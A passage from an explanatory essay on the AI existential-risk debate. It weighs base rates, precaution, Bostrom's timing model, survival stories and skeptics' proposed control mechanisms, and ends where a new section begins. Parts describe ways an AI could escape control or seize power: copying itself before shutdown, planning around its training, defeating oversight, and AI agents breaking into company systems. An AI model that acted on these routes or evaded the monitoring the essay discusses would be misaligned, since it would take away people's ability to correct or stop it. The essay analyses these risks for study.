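Carlsmith's calculation is a model in the limited sense that readers can change a probability and see how the total changes. Researchers can fit an epidemic model to counts of infections and deaths, but nobody has comparable counts for superintelligence. Cowen's demand is therefore a good reason to distrust any precise figure, high or low. Skeptics also lack the data to fit a model showing that the risk is one in a million.

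Cowen also asks why people who expect a catastrophe don't bet against the stock market. *Betting on AI risk* gives two common answers. Some people say they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and got rich. But this shows only that they expected AI to be valuable, which most skeptics of loss-of-control risk expect too. Others say markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee.

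A bet on extinction is also awkward because whoever predicted it could not collect. To avoid this, the skeptic could pay $1,000 now, and the worried person could pay back $2,000 in ten years if the world still exists. But someone who borrowed $1,000 from a bank at 5% interest would repay only about $1,630 after ten years, and extinction would cancel that debt too. Even someone certain of doom has no reason to take the bet if a bank offers a better deal. Refusing to bet is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, and agreeing to bet would show what a person believes but not that the belief is true.

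### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that it was still right to go ahead. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). "MR" is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*, and the fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, he argued, nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and that would be a reason to worry.

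He considers three ways to repair Cowen's argument. One uses the rule about rare events. Things that could kill everyone have almost never done so, and if the future is too uncertain for strong evidence, people should keep their low initial estimate of the risk. Thorstad relies on a similar rule when he objects that the intelligence explosion is a very strong claim with weak support.

The rule is sound. Suppose the base rate for a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and someone finds evidence that would be ten times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. The probability rises to about 1%. Raising it to 50% would require evidence about a thousand times as likely. So a low base rate makes it hard to justify near-certainty of doom, but fairly ordinary evidence can raise the estimated risk from 0.1% to 1%.

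The base rate is hard to choose. Alexander imagines someone who counts a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed humanity, and puts the rate at about zero. He answers that a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, and the older one was wiped out each time, so the rate is about 100%. He calls this "reference class tennis" and thinks neither side can win without arguing that its comparison is better.

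Neither comparison is very good. Some of the older species may have gradually evolved into the newer ones rather than being killed off by them. A hundred safe inventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the outset. Under this rule, the chance that the next trial is a disaster after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after a hundred inventions. A skeptic can fairly say that this is too high for inventions in general, since most of them, like the zip fastener, could never have killed everyone. But the skeptic is then arguing from what AI is like rather than from the base rate.

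Another repair is to list a hundred possible futures and give extinction, as one of them, a 1% chance. Alexander replies that the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, and adding more such possibilities can make the danger look smaller even when one has learned nothing new.

The last way to repair the argument is to assign zero probability to whatever nobody has proved. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied this, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

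Alexander's rule for complete ignorance is also open to question. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But a person who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% to extinction, 50% to universal slavery and 50% to universal immortality, which adds up to 150%. He found the same problem of how to divide up the possibilities in the list of a hundred futures. Ignorance doesn't support 50% any more than it supports 1%. Alexander is right, though, that "distant possibility" is too vague to be useful, because it could mean 1% or 33%, which was his own estimate in 2023.

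### Precaution and the duty to show safety

The precautionary principle is the best-known version of the rule about losses. Under this principle, when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm, people should not postpone preventive measures just because the science is uncertain. Governments have mostly applied it to the environment and to potentially harmful technologies.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend the precautionary principle to extinction from AI. They argue that the principle is part of general international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate the danger. They find that existing laws barely address this danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that certain systems can be shut down safely but doesn't address extinction directly. Lawyers still disagree about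 the exact content of the principle, so the legal claim is contestable.

The argument for taking existential risk from AI seriously doesn't require a high probability. Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of an existential threat don't claim it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can discount it. It is therefore hard to refute the argument by finding gaps in Carlsmith's reasoning, because gaps leave the risk uncertain.

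But the precautionary principle can also be a reason not to delay AI. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would also cause irreversible harm to everyone who died in the meantime. The principle is a good answer to someone who wants proof before doing anything. But a government can't use it to decide whether to spend a million dollars on safety tests or to close every data centre, because that depends on the sizes of the risks.

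Stuart Russell would put the burden of proof on developers. Drug companies already face a similar rule. If a trial gives ambiguous results, the regulator withholds approval, even though nobody has shown that the drug is harmful. The company chose to make the drug, will profit from it and knows most about it, so it is in the best position to provide the evidence. Applying such a rule to AI would not require anyone to estimate the probability of extinction first.

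It is hard to decide what would count as proof. A drug company can test a new medicine on a few hundred volunteers and stop if they fall ill, but a developer can't safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power by giving it the opportunity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, grants that a rule allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but warns that precise and sensible criteria could be difficult to write. A standard that is too strict would amount to a ban, while one that is too loose would only make companies fill in forms. Russell's position implies that a ban would be acceptable in the first case, because a product nobody can show to be safe should stay off the market. Whether that is a good answer depends on what people lose by waiting.

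### A break-even example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a year's delay in advanced AI means that 600,000 people die whom it would have saved, perhaps by curing one major disease. About 8.3 billion people are alive. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

600,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.00007,

or about 0.007 percentage points. If the risk were 5% and a year of research cut it by a tenth, to 4.5%, the delay would save about 41 million expected lives. That is nearly 70 times its cost, without counting future generations.

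The answer changes if the delay removes very little risk. With a total risk of 0.01%, a cut of a tenth would be 0.001 points, and the delay would cost about seven times as many lives as it saved. It also changes if the delay costs more:

| What a year's delay costs | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 600,000 lives | 0.007 points |
| 6 million lives | 0.07 points |
| 62 million lives, about as many people as die in a year | 0.75 points |

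A pause can increase the risk. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of pushing research into secret military programmes, which would raise the risk by 0.3 points, and otherwise lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On average, the pause raises the risk by about 0.03 points, so it isn't worth any sacrifice. Someone can oppose a pause on these grounds and still think the risk is very large.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

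Bostrom did more than almost anyone to spread the worry about superintelligence, but in his 2026 paper he sets out how much people alive today might lose by waiting for it. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

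(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait and launch later. In Bostrom's model of this choice, everyone has a constant yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₀ = 1/40, and a much smaller one after a successful launch, m₁ = 1/1,400. The chance p that a launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. It follows from his formula that waiting is worthwhile at the start only if p is falling by more than

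m₀(1 − p) − m₁ per year.

The first term is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The second is a small credit for the extra year of ordinary life. If the risk starts at 5%, it has to fall by about 2.3 percentage points a year, which is more than 300 times the break-even figure when 600,000 lives are at stake.

The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

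| How much of the remaining risk research removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if research is neither so slow that waiting is pointless nor so fast that a short wait is enough. The length of the wait also depends on other assumptions. For example, if people value next year's life 3% less than this year's, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the prospect of living for centuries is worth less to them now.

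Assuming a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40 makes short delays look more harmful than they are. That rate means more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. With the real number, a 5% risk would have to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points in the first year for the delay to do as much good as harm. Research that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by half a point, so a year's delay would come close to that threshold.

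Bostrom also does not argue against every pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work to less careful countries, or let better chips pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. It might also become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

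The most common objection is that the model leaves out future generations and treats people alive today as if they cared mostly about the length and quality of their own lives. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, several readers pointed out that people also want their children to live and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it is one part of a plausible view and worth studying separately. He added that governments already spend much more on current citizens than on people who might be born in the distant future.

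The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating. Consent matters even more because, by Bostrom's own account, someone old or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and healthy.

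The people who decide may also have unusual interests. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more risk. This is a reason to leave the decision to someone other than the developer, whichever deployment date is best.

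### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some critics object that the rule about losses can justify anything, because if a loss is large enough, even an absurdly small chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you a trillion times over by magic. You don't believe him, but however small you think the chance is, he can promise enough to make up for it.

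Some arguments about existential risk do have this form. In a 2013 paper, which Häggström quotes, Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That is true only if about 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. Häggström is very worried about AI, but in a 2016 book he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the claim literally.

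The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. Carlsmith's original figure was 5%, and Casper gives 5–10%. People buy insurance and wear seat belts against much smaller risks, and the break-even example works without counting future generations. If these figures are roughly right, the comparison with Pascal's mugger fails. Whether anyone can estimate them reliably is a separate problem, and a skeptic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can still make that comparison.

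The Pascal's mugging objection also applies better to some actions than to others. Even if the total risk is 10%, one more research grant might lower it by only a ten-billionth. A charity that multiplied this figure by 10¹⁶ future lives would be reasoning much like the mugger's victim, because it could hardly tell a ten-billionth from zero, or even be sure that the grant would not make things worse. A treaty that might lower the risk by a percentage point doesn't raise the same problem.

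### Skeptics and science deniers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks people who worry about AI risk have already met their burden of proof. He compares some skeptics to people who deny climate change, and warns that they could cause similarly dangerous delays. He defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He cites open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centres as signs of a consensus. He suggests that skeptics may lack the right expertise, not know the literature, or have careers that depend on AI.

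The comparison depends on that consensus. Climate scientists can point to temperature records, carbon dioxide measurements and models tested against both. On AI, open letters show that many people are worried, and AI safety researchers were probably worried before they joined the field. Druzin and colleagues, who want states to act, say there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat.

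Yampolskiy also describes a panel of experts that the main American association for AI research convened in 2009. The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. If majority expert opinion decided who was a denier, the people worried about these outcomes would have counted as deniers in 2009.

He partly concedes the point himself, writing that "denialism" is the right word for rejecting the risks of existing systems, but that "skepticism" is reasonable for future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. The distinction is a good one, because anyone who now claims that AI agents could never break into another company's computers is denying a documented event, while someone who doubts that such agents will one day disempower humanity is not.

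Yampolskiy's best argument against dismissing the risk is that someone could design a dangerous AI on purpose, and that no improvement in alignment would prevent this. The argument shows that the risk is greater than zero, but to show that the risk is large, he would need evidence that such a person could build a system powerful enough to defeat everyone else's defences.

### What "negligible" requires

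A skeptic who calls the danger unproven has to show that the arguments for it have important gaps. Grace, Gallow and Thorstad have done much of this work. But someone can accept all their objections and still put the risk at 3%, so showing that the danger is unproven doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is or what to do about it.

"Negligible" is a claim about the size of the risk, and it needs support as much as a prediction of doom does. The skeptic should say which precautions the risk is too small to justify. In the example with 600,000 lives, any total risk below about 1 in 14,000 is too small to justify a year's delay, because the delay would be expected to lose more lives than it saved even if it removed all of the risk. If the delay would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is about 1 in 1,400. A risk too small to justify the delay might still justify safety tests that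 cost a few million dollars and delay nothing.

An argument against delaying advanced AI does not show that the risk is negligible. If research removes a tenth of the danger each year, launching at once is the best choice in Bostrom's simplest timing model whenever the risk is below about 19%, and few people would call a 19% chance of extinction negligible.

To show that the risk is small, a skeptic needs positive reasons to think that superintelligence will not arrive or that people would keep control of it, and those reasons must be strong enough to support the skeptic's low estimate.

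## The demand to explain why superintelligence would stay under human control

People who worry about superintelligence often ask skeptics to explain how it would stay under human control. Stuart Russell asks how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. Geoffrey Hinton says he knows of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, and his usual example is a baby's influence over its mother. Yoshua Bengio reviews common objections in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* and stresses that nobody yet knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend.

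Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, makes a similar point about the AI industry in TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. She finds it odd that some leaders expect AI to solve the world's problems in ways nobody has thought of, but think it is "not so brilliant that it can't escape whatever control constraints we think of". This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes enormous abilities when promising solutions and modest ones when discussing safety, but it doesn't apply to a skeptic who expects modest abilities in both cases.

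### What the question asks for

Anyone who asks why superintelligence would stay under human control is assuming that it will exist. A skeptic can reject that assumption, name something that would keep superintelligence under control, or refuse to answer for now.

Refusing to explain why superintelligence would stay under human control is more reasonable than it may sound. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who collected many such remarks in a survey, reply that waiting would be like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. They also discuss the popular comparison between worrying about AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The usual answer is that companies are already spending heavily on the journey,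 so someone should consider how people will breathe there.

Littman is right that nobody can design every detail of a safeguard for an unknown machine. But someone who knows too little about a car to design its airbag also can't promise that its passengers will survive a crash. His argument is a reason to postpone some of the engineering work, and it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

People could also survive without controlling a superintelligence. It might ignore every order, spend its time on mathematics and leave people to carry on as before. A skeptic could therefore answer that it would not stay under human control and that this would be fine. It is hard to be confident in this answer, because people would depend on the system's goals staying harmless and would have no way to correct them.

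### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question into a list. They start from a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these two claims must be false. The three philosophers describe four main ways this could happen:

1. The science is too hard, so nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
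2. Somebody could build one, but humanity bans the research.
3. Extremely powerful systems exist, and their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Some of them do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They call these survival stories technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. They count humanity as surviving if it avoids extinction, its population does not suffer a drastic and lasting fall, and people can still make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems ran the government but left people free in their personal lives. They consider a period of a few thousand years, much longer than most skeptics have in mind.

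The long period makes a technical plateau less likely. If Marcus is right that language models can't plan well enough, dangerous systems might be delayed by decades, but researchers would have many centuries to find another method. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. A skeptic talking only about the next fifty years can reasonably consider a plateau more likely than Cappelen and colleagues do.

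A ban would also have to last. If it covered only systems more capable than today's, people would argue about where the line is. A ban on all machine learning would have a clearer boundary, and a ban on programming languages would be stricter still, but both would take away technology people use every day. Monitoring the specialised chips that large models need looks more practical. The main obstacle is competition, since each country or company gains by continuing while the others stop.

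Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident might change this. The *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the use of passenger airships. An AI accident would be most likely to lead to a ban if it were large, if an AI system had clearly caused it, and if no small repair could have prevented it. But they point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor the machines that pollute. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training, far short of a permanent worldwide ban.

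If accidents lead to bans, preventing an accident can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They recommend being ready to turn an accident into effective policy when one occurs. They do not suggest causing accidents or letting every accident happen.

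The alignment story needs less than it might seem to, because AI systems would not have to love people or share their values. It would be enough if they had no wish to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues still see several problems:

- Companies will want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, so the systems' goals will conflict with some people's interests.
- Almost any goal requires energy and computing power, which people also want.
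- An AI with no interest in human affairs would be useless to its developer. If it flew off to explore space, the developer would build another one that stayed and worked.
- Present training methods rely heavily on people's judgements of a model's answers, and may not scale to much more capable systems.

The first problem is the least worrying, because conflict need not mean destruction. A lawyer works for one client against another without wanting to destroy either. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in a later reply to their critics, and say that their objections only lower the probability that alignment succeeds. The point about indifferent AI is better, because developers would keep building new superintelligences after the first harmless one, and each would have to be harmless too.

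Oversight has to work for a very long time. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. To keep the risk of failure below 10% for a thousand years, the yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 9,500. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can reach this standard, because most safety methods depend at some point on a fallible person, program or switch.

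This calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If it started at 0.1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total chance over all time would be only about 1%. Better AI could help lower the yearly chance by improving the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger would not improve at the same rate, so each new ability could bring a dangerous period before the safeguards caught up. Developers might also use any improvement in safety to build something more powerful. This is plausible while companies are competing, but much less certain over thousands of years, when the competition might end.

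### What four half-reliable safeguards leave

If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them fail is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues work through several other combinations. Each figure is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that all fail |
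|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

For the total risk to fall below 0.1%, four equally good safeguards must each fail less than about 18% of the time. But the question about control assumes that superintelligence already exists, which rules out two of the four, a technical plateau and a successful ban. If the other two, alignment and oversight, each fail half the time, the chance that both fail is 25%. To bring this below 0.1%, each must fail less than about 3% of the time.

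The safeguards may also fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole problem is hard. If it is hard, each safeguard fails 80% of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 20% of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%.

This is more than three times the figure for independent safeguards, because the first failure is a sign that the problem is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. After three safeguards have failed, the fourth has a 79% chance of failing.

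Correlation matters even more to someone arguing that the total risk is very low. Suppose each safeguard fails only 18% of the time overall, but there is a 5% chance that the problem is so hard that each one fails 90% of the time. The chance that all four fail is then about 3.3%, compared with 0.1% if the failures were independent. Even if the safeguards never failed together in the easier cases, the skeptic would have to lower that 5% to about 0.15% to get back to a total of 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for correlation by making each figure conditional on the earlier failures. Those figures are hard to choose, because few people can easily imagine a world in which the science was possible, the ban failed and alignment failed as well.

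Some failures could make other safeguards more likely to work. If a visible failure of oversight killed thousands of people, governments might enact the ban they had refused. This kind of correlation would lower the total risk, provided the failure was small enough for humanity to survive.

The list could also be too short, and the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that any survival story missing from it makes the calculated risk too high. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their method does give an upper bound. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list may miss something, they say, but most likely not the main reasons.

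Unlike a party, though, the arrival of superintelligence is not a familiar event. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an earlier model with a similar structure, includes the possibility that an AI makes its own goals safe even if its designers failed to. The risk depends heavily on how many such safeguards there are. Five independent safeguards that each work half the time leave a 3% risk, and ten leave 0.1%. A skeptic could reach a negligible figure by naming ten, but would have to show that they were independent.

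Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, explains that the method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for survival stories, or ways humanity could avoid this. Carlsmith's method starts from survival and looks for paths to disaster. Leaving out survival stories makes the first method's risk estimate too high, while leaving out paths to disaster makes Carlsmith's too low. The results are close, at 6.25% for the moderate optimist and about 5% for Carlsmith's original figures, but this is partly a coincidence because both depend on numbers that users choose.

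### What the main skeptics answer

The table sets out how the main skeptics respond to the question about control.

| Skeptic | Whether superintelligence will arrive | What would keep it under control | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Doubts that the usual idea of it makes sense | Careful engineering, and not building an all-powerful machine | How engineers would recognise a dangerous machine in time |
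| LeCun | Yes, but not through language models | Goals and guardrails built into the system | How to get the guardrails right, and what happens if language models get there first |
| Marcus | Not soon, and not from language models alone | His argument is about timing and reliability | Why later systems would be controllable |
| Melanie Mitchell | Not without human-like common sense | A system that understood people would not take orders absurdly literally | Why understanding people would make it act in their interests |
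| Belrose and Pope | Their argument doesn't depend on denying it | Training produces the behaviour that it rewards | Whether this holds for a system that can plan around its training |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt that the usual idea of it makes sense | Limited access, monitoring, fail-safes and institutions | Whether the limits would withstand superhuman hacking and persuasion |
| Hanson | Expects many AI systems, with none suddenly far ahead | Laws that the systems need for dealing with one another | Why the systems would keep extending those laws to people |
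| Thorstad | Doubts rapid self-improvement | Argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking fails | A positive reason to expect control |
| Gebru and Bender | Reject the framing | Laws that hold companies responsible | What would happen if the companies succeeded |
| Cowen | Thinks nobody can foresee the outcome | Names no mechanism | Why an unforeseeable outcome would probably be safe |

Some of the gaps may be due to where the debate takes place. Swoboda and colleagues note that criticism of existential-risk arguments gets extensive media coverage but much less academic attention. An interview or a newspaper column leaves little room to explain how a control system would work.

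Skeptics have addressed this question. LeCun, Belrose and Pope, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Hanson each offer a mechanism. Belrose and Pope's has the best experimental support, because researchers have repeatedly changed models' behaviour through training. LeCun's design is easier to inspect in principle, but the leading systems don't use it. Nobody has yet tested either approach on a system that is much better at finding its developers' mistakes than they are.

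Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism is the most practical for AI systems only somewhat more capable than today's. In their essay, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe a world with advanced AI in which people and organisations remain in control, then ask what comes after it and answer, "We do not know." This is honest, but the demand is about that later period. To meet it, they would have to show that systems of the kind Russell has in mind are impossible or very far away.

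Hanson's answer depends on AI systems being able to restrain one another. Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to show why having many might help. In it, each superintelligence has a 50% chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 50% chance of survival, but if there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned half might secure about half the world's resources, enough for people to live on. The result is worse if the systems fight, if one misaligned system can easily kill everyone, or if making a system safe also makes it weaker. People also could not deter the systems, since deterrence works only between opponents with roughly comparable power.

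Many people outside this group have simpler answers. The physicist Michael Nielsen replies to several of them in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). He responds to the claim that nobody would build machines with agendas of their own by arguing that buyers reward independence in assistants, trading systems and military robots. He disputes the claim that people would never hand machines much power by pointing to guided missiles and to the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack if the leadership died. These examples show that people sometimes delegate deadly decisions to machines, though a missile is a narrow tool that can't use its power to gain more.

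The simplest answer is that people could switch the machine off, though it might first copy itself or become indispensable. Nielsen compares this to switching off Facebook or X, which would be hard even if most people agreed that the platforms did more harm than good. Druzin and colleagues also expect difficulties but concede that people may manage to disable a runaway system. An off switch is a useful safeguard, but it is much more useful if people recognise that a system is dangerous before they depend on it.

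Skeptics can combine their answers. Someone might put the chance of a technical plateau at 50% and the chance of a ban, if there is no plateau, at 10%. If neither happens, they might give alignment and oversight an 80% chance each of working. The total risk would then be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.8%. To reach 0.1% with the same first two figures, alignment and oversight would each have to fail less than 5% of the time. None of the mechanisms in the table has evidence strong enough to support a failure rate that low.

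### Chimpanzees and unsolvable problems

The lack of a convincing mechanism doesn't prove that control would fail. People who ask why superintelligence would stay under human control often point to chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but less intelligent, and whose survival now depends largely on human decisions.

The comparison with chimpanzees and humans shows that greater intelligence can bring power over another species, but it is little evidence of how likely that is with AI. People can design AI systems, choose what they learn, read their internal states and test thousands of copies before releasing one, even if they do these things imperfectly. Chimpanzees did none of this with the first humans. The comparison also rests on essentially one case, since humans are the only species that has gained this much power.

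Counterexamples have similar problems. Ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do, and prison guards control inmates who may be cleverer than they are. But the gap between two people is small compared with the gap that defines superintelligence, and the guards also have weapons, walls and the support of the state. In Hinton's example, a baby controls its mother because evolution gave mothers a strong drive to care for their babies. That is encouraging if developers can give AI systems something similar, but working out how to do so is the alignment problem.

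Some people claim a mathematical proof that control is impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021, use a result from the theory of computation. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker existed that could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
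2. Take any harmless program P. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful only if P finishes. The checker would therefore also reveal whether P finishes.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish.
5. So the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but engineers only need one that works for the programs they want to run. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that no method can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a whole-number solution, but anyone can see that 2x = 6 does. A checker could also approve only programs that it can prove safe, though it would then reject many harmless ones.

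The result therefore doesn't show that any particular AI system is uncontrollable. But nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will behave safely in the world, partly because it is hard to define "harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it. That problem would remain even if Turing's result were false.

Complete isolation is another possible form of control. Alfonseca and colleagues mention shutting a superintelligence inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. They point out that this would also give up the system's benefits, and they cite Bostrom's argument that even a narrow channel of communication can't fully guarantee safety. A channel that allowed only "yes" or "no" answers would still be much safer than an internet connection, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on the system would be under pressure to widen it.

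### The developers' dispute about handing over decisions

In late 2026, the companies building advanced AI argued in public about whether people should stay in control of it.

On 25 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would and should safely hand some of its authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Altman and Wang both opposed giving AI control over society. Anthropic's rivals had a commercial interest in making the company look extreme.

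Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In the post, quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea" and distinguished governing people from doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reported that he also called some rivals' talk about human agency "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they too were releasing increasingly capable automation.

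The distinction between tasks and government is useful, but many decisions fall in between. An AI that designs a drug is doing a task, but one that also chooses which diseases to study, runs the trials and advises the regulator has a lot of influence over public health, even if an official signs every document.

Dean Ball, who now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, had described the problem a month earlier in a lecture at Harvard. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture, gives his own views rather than the company's. In it, he imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the business down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems, and so do their competitors. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect this to end human primacy, and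 he wants to prevent that.

It is less clear how humans would stay in control. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that his remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. Humans would stay in charge, but most would have little say. A similar objection applies to Amodei's appeal to democracy. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such machines at all, and the companies have already made that decision for them.

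Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the industry's position as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies dislike the idea of handing over control but have nothing better to offer, and that the only sound alternative is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a more hopeful proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which is to use well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep the dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Barak thinks this would fail at the current pace of AI progress. His plan needs a limit on that pace, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

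The dispute among developers weakens any skeptic's assumption that the builders must have found a solution. It doesn't show that control is impossible, because developers can disagree about a plan that would work. In the post quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei repeated Anthropic's statement from early November that it did not think Claude could safely build successive frontier models without people supervising and understanding the work. According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball, who rejects the idea that one superintelligence could transform the world overnight, wrote in September that experts could no longer, or soon would not be able to, give robust assurances about how the most advanced systems would behave.

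### A superintelligence that obeys

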